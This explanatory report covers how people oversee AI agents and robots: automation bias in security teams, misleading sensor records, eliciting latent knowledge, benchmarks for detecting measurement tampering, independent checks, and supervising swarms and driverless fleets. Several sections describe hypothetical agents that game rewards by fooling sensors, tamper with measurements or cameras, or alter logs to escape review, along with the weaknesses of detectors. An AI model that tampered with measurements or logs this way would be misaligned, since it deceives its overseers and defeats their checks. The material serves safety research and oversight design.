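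*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in computer security each judged four simulated alerts with each style of explanation. A *counterfactual* explanation states what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

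| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The last two styles led to significantly better decisions than the first two, but the difference between 78% and 82% was not significant. The written reasoning was the quickest to use, but some novices accepted it uncritically. Rajhans still recommends it as the main style for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a second step. That seems risky if junior analysts are the most likely to stop at the first step.

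Every participant saw some explanation, so the study also can't show whether any style was better than none. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means that people trusted the AI more, which is good only if the AI was reliable. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary because the sample was small.

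Counterfactuals are promising for data that people can't read, since they show the overseer what to check. An analyst can look up whether an address is on a list of known threats much faster than they can reinvestigate the alert. But a counterfactual covers only the evidence that the agent considered. For the alert about the guessed web addresses, the agent could truthfully have said that it would have escalated it if its search had found related activity.

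### Experts and everyday use

Experience on the job may offer some protection against automation bias. Among the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and earned more by working quickly. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar difference on easy identification tasks, where the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower for participants from West Point, the US Army's academy, than for the general public.

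Bono's results seem to contradict this, because professional analysts doing a familiar task showed a strong bias. The conditions may explain part of the disagreement. The emails came from another company, mistakes harmed nobody, and the pay rewarded speed, so the analysts had some of the same incentives as crowd workers. They also saw the verdict before forming a view. Analysts protecting their own company might be more careful, but they would also be more tired and have more cases waiting. In the field study of the Companion, experienced analysts accepted every "benign" verdict it gave.

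The 25 SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks they discussed, ahead of invented information and data leaks. A few admitted that they did not always check an AI's output. One manager said this habit could develop when people see that the tool works, then "they skip the review, because it's easier", and eventually the AI makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Others mentioned time pressure, exhaustion, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine.

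The interviewees disagreed about remedies. Many wanted the AI to give its reasons and sources, but one warned that a model can reason soundly and still be wrong, and another that its citations are not always reliable. Some thought only experts can reliably spot its errors, which is a problem if juniors benefit most from its help. A majority wanted the AI to err on the side of false alarms. Bono's trial gives them some support, because analysts spent more time on emails marked malicious and were more willing to accept that an email was harmless. But more false alarms would bring back some of the overload the AI was supposed to relieve.

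Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* describes a 2026 survey of 536 security and IT professionals by SANS, a training organization. In the survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. These figures include only the errors that people noticed. According to a SANS instructor, practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. In Bono's trial, however, the damage came from the verdict that an email was harmless.

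Controlled tests also show why people keep using these tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts investigated simulated alerts 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurately with a product called Dropzone AI. Afterward, 94% of participants viewed AI in security more favorably. Automation bias can persist even when average accuracy improves, because an AI that is usually right can improve most decisions while its rare errors go unchallenged. The more favorable view could add to the problem, since in the experiment with 2,784 people, those with a more favorable attitude toward AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

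A SOC could use Bono's method to measure how carefully its own analysts review the agent's verdicts. It would occasionally reverse the agent's verdict on an old, fully investigated case, put the case in the queue, and record whether an analyst objects. If analysts object to a smaller share of these cases each month, they are reviewing less carefully, even if their agreement with the agent makes it look like the agent is working well.

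## When the record itself is wrong or missing

Hiding the agent's verdict makes analysts judge the evidence themselves, but the evidence can also be wrong. If readings are false, an accurate summary of them is false too, and an alarm won't go off if its sensor has frozen at a normal value. Rerunning a query on an altered log returns the same altered answer.

### Four ways a record can fail

Sometimes nobody collected the data. A plant may have no sensor near the point where a pipe leaks, or a company may not record logins to an old server. The gap can look like a period when nothing happened, and the agents in the triage tests tended to treat a search that returned nothing as a sign of safety.

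Sensors can also break or drift. In *SoK*, a survey of failures in computer-controlled physical systems, Bulusu (2025) notes that drift adds a slowly growing error that may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to swing back and forth. Suppose a reactor's thermometer starts out accurate but reads too low by another 1°C each month. After six months, a controller that holds the reading at 170°C will have the reactor at 176°C, while the operator's screen still shows a flat trend line at 170°C.

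An outsider can falsify readings, sometimes without touching any software. Bulusu describes an attack in which a tone at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope vibrate and register rotation that isn't happening, which destabilizes the drone. Attackers can also keep false readings within the range of ordinary noise so the readings pass statistical checks.

An agent's own actions can make sensor readings misleading even when the log records them correctly. Suppose an agent earns a high score for keeping a tank's thermometer reading near a target. Without any plan to deceive, it might learn to send cold water past the thermometer while the rest of the tank overheats.

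### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open when the pressure fell. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

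The indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The light worked correctly, but no instrument directly showed the operators whether the valve was open or closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. Other readings pointed to a leak, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind.

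The plant also had no instrument to show whether water covered the reactor core. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. The staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, was high enough. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they were afraid of filling the pressurizer completely, and the core overheated and partly melted.

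Bulusu uses the term *control-semantic fault* for cases where the computer's model of a system no longer matches the physical system, even though the software has no obvious bug. One example is a drone carrying a heavier load than it is configured for. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they took a high level in one tank to mean that another was full.

An AI agent's log of its own actions can be misleading. If an agent writes "account disabled" after sending the command to disable an account, the entry shows only that the agent sent the command. To find out whether the account still works, the overseer needs to check the login server or try to log in.

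### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that took over industrial controllers and changed the speed of the motors they ran. *S3A* (2012), a proposal for protecting such controllers, explains that operators were unaware of the infection because the information they received showed everything working correctly. The software was on infected systems for a long time, perhaps months, before anyone detected it.

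Stuxnet's likely target was Iran's plant at Natanz, which enriched uranium by spinning it very fast in thousands of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. They consider Stuxnet a plausible but unproven cause. They could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was built to attack, these centrifuges often broke anyway, and a manufacturing fault could explain some of the losses. Iranian officials claimed that the damage was minor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (2010).

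The evidence of damage came from outside the control system. International inspectors reported every few months how many groups of centrifuges were installed and running, and in one report they indicated that 11 of the 18 groups in one part of the plant had been disconnected. An inspector can see a disconnected machine regardless of what the control screens show. The plant's total production of enriched uranium would have been a poor guide to the damage, since it rose during the same months.

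An attacker can make screens look normal by replaying genuine readings recorded earlier. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes a way to detect this. The control system adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond. For example, it might vary a pump's speed by up to 1%, which should produce matching small changes in the flow. A recording from last week would contain last week's changes, which would not match the current signal.

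The random signal disturbs the process slightly, and an attacker who knows the signal can calculate the right response and fake it. If the AI agent itself is the suspect, separate equipment would have to add the signal and keep it secret from the agent, because an agent that sets the pump's speed knows its own commands.

### Asking an agent what it knows

An agent that predicts a system well may have worked out things that the sensors do not show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the agent to report them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on this problem in December 2021. A passage quoted on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras.

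In the standard example, an AI guards a vault holding a diamond, which the owner can see only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owner still sees a diamond, but the AI may have correctly predicted what the camera would show because it worked out that the photograph was there. How could developers train the AI to answer truthfully when the owner asks whether the diamond is safe?

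People could ask the model many questions to which they know the answers and reward it for getting them right. But the model would do equally well by reporting what happened in the vault or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. These answers differ only when the camera misleads people, who then don't know which answer to reward.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Its goal in *Prizes for ELK proposals* is to get honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Even for these questions, ARC's researchers could describe a case where each training strategy they had thought of would leave the model giving plainly bad answers. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, and noted that such cases may or may not come up in practice.

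### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test detectors of measurement tampering, which means making measurements indicate success when the desired outcome has not occurred. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a correct answer that the detector does not see during training.

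In the vault version, the text is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" then add, remove or change things. Three measurements check whether anything in the list shines like a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

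In the *trusted* training examples, the programs are simple and the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* examples include more complicated programs, and the detector gets their measurements but not the truth. This split imitates a company that understands what an agent does early in training but not later. The vault data contains 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so anyone who relied on three positive measurements would be wrong one time in five.

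Most of the methods begin by training a language model to predict the measurements. To do this well, the model may need to work out whether the diamond is there. The researchers then look for this knowledge with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

- Probing for evidence of tampering uses examples where the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tried to fool them and only partly succeeded. The probe learns to recognize these examples and then looks for similar signs where all the measurements are positive.
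- Dirtiness probing learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look the least like trusted examples.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the part of the internal activity that most directly indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, hoping that the probe will pick up the truth instead.

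A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out some of the untrusted data so that the prediction is less likely to depend on signs of tampering.

Each detector's score is its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table also gives the AUROC for predicting individual measurements, which shows how well the model learned each task.

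| Examples | Measurements | Predicting a measurement | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transactions | 0.92 | All three probes beat the baselines, but were far from perfect |
| Texts revised under certain conditions | Positive emotions, predictions, film references | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines |
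| Short computer functions | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 0.77 | No method beat the baselines |

For the vault, Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four methods came close to a probe trained with the correct answers, and in another that all four did.

The failure on computer functions is discouraging because this task is the closest to a problem developers already face. In one example, a function is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and would pass any test that adds a number to itself. Roger and colleagues are unsure whether the methods or the examples caused the failure. Two of the four datasets contain no failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence behind.

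The researchers also planted all the tampering themselves, and no agent was trying to avoid the detectors. An agent that had learned to tamper without failing would leave few inconsistent measurements to train a probe on.

Later experiments on hidden knowledge show some progress. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give right answers in a context marked by the name Alice and systematically wrong ones in a context marked by Bob. On questions harder than any used to train the probes, the best method scored 0.79 in the Bob context, recovering 75% of the gap between what could be read from the models in the two contexts.

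*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) instead tested detectors that flag unusual internal activity. On one dataset, their average score was 0.909 for a Mistral model but only 0.494 for a Meta model. Across all five datasets compared, the Meta model's averages were between 0.415 and 0.529, about as good as guessing. Some individual detectors scored up to 0.987 on the Mistral model, but a developer would need examples with known answers to know which to use. Neither experiment involved an agent that interfered with sensors. A plant that relied on one of these detectors would be much safer if it also had a second thermometer.

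### Measuring the same thing in another way

Plants often install three sensors for an important quantity and act on what at least two of them show. If each sensor fails to register a dangerous pressure 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03% (3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.01). When the sensors give a number, such as a temperature, the control system can use the middle reading. If three thermometers show 140, 171 and 172°C, it uses 171°C and flags the first thermometer for inspection.

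Physical laws offer another check. In a *mass balance*, what flows into a tank minus what flows out must equal the change in its contents, provided that no reaction turns the material into something the meters don't count. Suppose the meters show 50 tonnes an hour flowing in and 42 flowing out. After two hours, the tank should contain 16 more tonnes. If the level gauge shows a rise of only four tonnes, 12 tonnes are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, or at least one instrument may be wrong.

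The balance does not show which, and it misses small discrepancies. If each flow meter can be off by 1% and the level gauge by half a tonne, the errors could add up to 2.3 tonnes in two hours, so a leak of one tonne an hour could go unnoticed. An agent that could alter only the level reading could also hide the larger leak by showing a rise of 16 tonnes. To rule this out, the overseer needs an independent measurement of the level, such as a glass gauge on the side of the tank.

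Security teams can compare data totals in a similar way. If a server's own log shows that it sent 2 gigabytes overnight but the firewall counted 4, at least one record is wrong. An intruder who controls the server would also have to get into the firewall to make the numbers match.

A second log is a useful check only if the agent cannot alter it. A company can have each machine immediately send a copy of its log to a separate, append-only server. The agent must not have an administrator's password for that server, or it could remove the append-only restriction. This setup prevents later tampering, but the server will also preserve any false readings it receives.

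### Limits that do not depend on the agent

A safety shutdown system can protect a plant even if the agent's data is wrong, because it has its own sensors, simple logic and equipment for stopping the process. For example, a separate thermometer might be wired to a switch that cuts off a reactor's heating at 200°C. The switch does not use the agent's readings, and the agent cannot change the limit. Engineers can test the switch by warming the thermometer, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent let the reactor get so hot.

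The centrifuges at Natanz had safety systems designed to empty them of gas quickly if something went wrong, but it is unclear how much these systems helped. Albright and colleagues report that analysts found nothing in Stuxnet that would stop the gas from being emptied, but it did switch off warnings and safety controls in the equipment it attacked. They could not determine whether other safety systems would have intervened.

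People can also defeat a working safety system. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute, and the operators reduced it to less than 100. If they had left it alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. The reactor had already shut down, but it still needed cooling because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as a safe state for each process and who may override the system that brings it there.

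Hard limits are most useful where the dangerous condition is easy to measure. In a SOC, for example, the login server could block an agent from disabling more than five accounts an hour. This would limit the damage from a malfunctioning agent without anyone reading its logs. It would not help with a wrongly closed alert, because closing an alert is a routine action and the harm comes from the attack that continues.

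### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

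The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system changes control logic, operators should set points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state. Staff should also learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, and keep the skills to run the plant by hand. The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

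CISA advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs and to prefer interpretable models where possible. But it considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial use. This caution seems right, because an explanation can be clear even when it is based on a false reading. CISA's advice on logging is more directly useful. It recommends that plants record the AI's inputs and outputs with time stamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

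The guidance recommends that plants set thresholds at which they return to conventional automation or manual control, and that they include AI failures in their safety and emergency procedures. It also favors systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back in. An AI that only receives a copy of the data has much less opportunity to alter the original.

All of this is voluntary. CISA also notes that existing international AI standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Each plant has to decide which thresholds to use and how separate its alternative sensors must be.

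### When independent checks fail together

Separate sensors are less independent than they look if one event can make them all fail, a problem engineers call *common-cause failure*. The event could be a power cut, a faulty software update or a technician calibrating every gauge against the same inaccurate reference. In the last case, the gauges would agree with one another, which would make the wrong reading more convincing.

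Even a few shared failures can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. If the three pressure sensors each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from an event that disables all three, then all three fail together 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least two fail rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring that chance below 0.1%.

Using different kinds of sensor helps, because the same fault is less likely to affect both a thermometer and a pressure gauge than two thermometers. But each kind needs its own spare parts, maintenance and training. Some failures of the extra sensors also cause false alarms. If any one of three sensors can shut down the plant, there will be about three times as many unnecessary shutdowns as with one sensor. Requiring two of the three to agree prevents most of these, but more dangers will be missed.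 Readings by a person are more independent of the control software, but if each one takes ten minutes, staff can check only a few gauges per shift.

An AI agent can become a common cause of failure as a company gives it more work. Suppose it starts by adjusting a reactor's temperature, and the company later lets it schedule the calibration of the reactor's three thermometers. If it keeps postponing calibration to avoid interrupting production, all three may drift in the same direction, including the one that triggers the safety shutdown.

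## Supervising many robots at once

Even if every sensor works, an operator in charge of several robots can miss a problem that does not appear in any one robot's data. Suppose two drones searching a town both cover the main street, but neither covers the street behind it. Each drone's record looks normal on its own, so the operator has to compare both routes with a map to notice the gap.

The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, and some problems involve three or more robots. Inspecting the robots one at a time does not solve this. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for teams of aircraft in which operators can look up what each aircraft observes, its goal, the messages it has received and its predicted path. At ten seconds per aircraft, checking a team of 100 would take nearly 17 minutes, and the first aircraft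 checked would have moved by then.

### Separate robots and swarms

Some robots work separately and need a person only now and then. Driverless taxis are mostly like this, since a car stuck in one district rarely affects a car in another. A *swarm* receives its commands as a group, and the robots divide the work among themselves. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), for example, the user marks regions of interest on a tablet. The robots communicate and keep adjusting their paths so that, over time, the swarm covers each region in proportion to its importance. The user gives the same command whether the swarm has five robots or 50, and does not decide which robot goes where.

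Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, discuss how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, twice as many take twice the effort. If the operator has to coordinate them by hand, the effort can grow faster. For instance, when two robots push a box by its corners, the operator must switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. Software that plans and coordinates the robots' movements can bring the effort close to constant, but the operator then depends on its account of what the group is doing.

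### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can handle. The usual approximation, which Taranta and colleagues credit to Olsen and Goodrich (2003), uses *neglect time* (NT) and *interaction time* (IT). NT is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and IT is how long the person needs to deal with it.

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can run for four minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 240 / 20 + 1 = 13. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can attend to 12 others. If each 20-second command went to a group of ten robots, the same operator could handle 13 groups, or 130 robots.

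The formula works only if the robots need help one at a time. If the times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), some requests will overlap. For 13 robots, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 48 seconds before the operator gets to a robot, with nearly three robots out of action on average. The operator is still idle 15% of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

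When returning to a robot, the operator also has to work out what it was doing and what has happened since. If this adds 20 seconds each time, fan-out falls from 13 to 7. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work in which one person could command 8 to 12 robots, depending on the circumstances, but only a few aircraft if the aircraft could not plan their own paths or avoid obstacles.

The more serious omission for an overseer is that the formula allows no time for checking robots that seem to be doing well. If a robot searches the wrong building without malfunctioning and nobody notices, it has a long neglect time, so poor oversight can make fan-out look higher.

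### One commander and 100 robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The evidence comes from OFFSET, a robot swarm program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021, small ground vehicles and drones searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Machine-readable tags stood for people, bombs and intelligence. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles, launched prepared plans, and added new tasks as information came in. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

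Two commanders, who had both helped develop the system, took turns. A program estimated their workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and room noise. It classified scores of 60 or more as overload, and 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) over 12 shifts reached that level. Because of rain, four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

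The overload came in bursts. On the day that invited visitors watched, 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest burst came the following day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue tasks over a failing network. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles automatically. The commander then had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A swarm has far too many robots for one person to manage individually in this way.

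These workload figures are rough. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The estimates therefore could not capture bursts of visual effort, although watching a swarm is largely visual work. Stress probably pushed other estimates too high by raising the commanders' heart rates. *GURU* emphasizes that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, while Adams and colleagues emphasize that it was usually normal, and the data fit both descriptions.

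The figure of 100 counts vehicles deployed over a period, so fewer may have been moving at any one time. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The study also measured the commanders' workload, not how often they noticed a vehicle doing the wrong thing.

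The commanders depended heavily on their displays. In strong wind, one commander launched a plan, but the display did not update the vehicles' positions. Drones of one model began falling almost immediately. Colleagues urged the commander to call the others back, but the commander could not issue the order until the data returned several minutes later. On another occasion, the data lagged by half a minute or more, and the team kept assigning tasks anyway, "flying blind," as one commander put it.

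The single commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the software that passed on commands, and told the commander which tasks to issue. The second team in the program, from the defense company Northrop Grumman, had one operator control 174 vehicles. According to Taranta and colleagues, that operator worked with a commander who set the plan, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, an officer in charge of field operations, and eight or nine field staff. Counting all of them and the operator, there were about 13 or 14 vehicles per person. Much of the field work was logistics, which better batteries and sturdier vehicles could reduce, but the commander and the engineer did part of the oversight.

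### When the swarm changes size

Robots break down, run out of power or join a mission late, so the operator's task keeps changing. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people. In the study, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

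In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of four to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. But people tended to rate the same number of drones as less work after a clip with fewer drones than after a clip with more. For example, ten drones seemed easier after eight than after 12. Mental effort may linger after a hard clip, or people may have given ratings close to their last one.

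In the second experiment, 18 people watched eight to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16. Changes of four had similar effects on workload to changes of two. The effect on workload faded with changes of eight or more, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Participants found increases slightly more surprising than decreases (about 2.3 versus 1.9 on a five-point scale).

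Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change "shocks" operators and resets their workload. This explanation needs another test because their hypothesis changed between versions of the paper. In the April version, they predicted the opposite of what happened, that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level. In the version published in July, they give the reset as their hypothesis. They suggest adding robots gradually and making some reductions large enough to trigger a reset, but they have little evidence for the second suggestion.

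The task was also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, because software can usually detect that a drone has vanished. An operator's time is better spent on problems that software does not recognize, but the experiment included none.

### What the operator sees

The commanders at Fort Campbell had several displays, most of which were summaries.

| Display | What it showed | Method |
|---|---|---|
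| Vehicle count | Available aircraft and ground vehicles, and whether their data was current | Summary |
| Task panel | Each task in progress, with its target, vehicles and status | Summary |
| Plan tree | The phases of the mission and what each step had to wait for | Summary of what should happen |
| Vehicle symbol | Battery, connection, equipment, current task and planned route | Summary of one robot |
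| Notifications | Disabled vehicles, failed tasks and newly found threats | Anomaly flag |

The commander could point at a step in the plan to highlight the vehicles assigned to it, and then inspect each one. Links from a summary to its sources help a reader check a written report in the same way. Being able to inspect each vehicle matters because a group display can hide a robot that has gone wrong. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and similar displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

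None of these displays is a checkable claim as it stands. A plan could become one if each step came with a test. For example, someone could check "Four drones will photograph every side of the church by 10:20" against the time-stamped photographs. A green mark next to the step shows only that the software has recorded it as complete.

The displays did not include adversarial critique either. The nearest thing was a simulator in which the team tested its plans before a mission, partly to find places where vehicles would get in one another's way. A second program could search for conditions that would make the plan fail, such as a closed road or the loss of the only drone with a downward-facing camera.

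Live video would show the operator something closer to the raw record, but it was not very useful outdoors in earlier OFFSET exercises because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited, and vehicles kept losing contact. Vehicles inside buildings had no connection at all.

A supervisor can still catch errors in the robots' reports. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes underground robots in a DARPA competition, where one person could interact with the robots after the start. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface. At Fort Campbell, the tags made objects easy to identify, so the commanders had less of this checking to do than they would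 have had with ordinary camera images.

People may not understand a plan for a group of robots even when it is clearly worded. In Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment, translating the robots' rules into English did not significantly help people judge them. A display designer could test how well operators understand a plan by planting faults in it and counting how many they find.

### How driverless cars get help

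Driverless taxi companies already have small teams supporting thousands of robots. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. There are fewer cars on the road per agent, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars rather than watch them drive. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo said that a car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous. The software assigns the question to a free worker with the right training, who might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The worker answers within seconds, then waits for a question from any other car. In the vast majority of cases, the car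 resolves the problem before the answer arrives, and it can also reject the advice.

Other companies use variations on this. A Motional car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. This saves time, but seeing the car's plan first encourages automation bias. The agent can at least check the plan against the car's outside cameras. At Tesla, remote staff answer a queue of requests and can, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

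A safe fallback is important because many cars may need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 1,000 cars send questions almost simultaneously. If each question takes 20 seconds, 70 human agents will need almost five minutes to answer them all. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more people or reduce the number of taxis available, so the staff's capacity can limit the size of the fleet.

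Outsiders cannot tell whether a ratio of 43 to one is comfortable, because they don't know how often the cars need help. By the fan-out formula, the ratio would be just workable if each car asked a question about once every 14 minutes and each question took 20 seconds, but a real service would need spare capacity. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo and several others called such figures confidential business information, though Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially as its software improved.

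### The car chooses when to ask

Fewer requests could mean that the car handles more situations correctly, or that it misses more of its own errors. A car that confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Each request is an anomaly flag that the car raises about itself, so the remote staff see only the problems the car detects.

Passengers can also alert Tesla's staff, who respond when a rider asks for help. A rider may notice that the car is heading the wrong way, and other drivers or the police may report dangerous driving. Someone overseeing a security agent has few such witnesses. Even with taxis, an empty car has no rider, and a witness may see nothing unusual until it is too late.

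Asking a person for help does not guarantee a good outcome either. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case neither the assistant nor the car caught the mistake.

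Markey's office is also concerned about delays in the connection, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. Such delays would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but they matter less when a stopped car is waiting for advice, as long as it checks the road again before moving.

Several companies audit their remote staff. Tesla reviews a random selection of help requests, and May Mobility searches its records for sessions that its staff could have handled better. These reviews can reveal bad answers, but they miss cases where a car should have requested help and didn't. To find those cases, reviewers would need to examine randomly chosen stretches of driving in which the car made no request, preferably without seeing what it did next.

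Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so reviewing one mile in 10,000 would mean watching about 400 miles, or 20 hours of video at 20 miles an hour. Reviewers could catch a mistake that happens every 50 miles. But a week's sample would have only a 0.4% chance of including a mistake that happens once in 100,000 miles, although the fleet would make it about 40 times that week.
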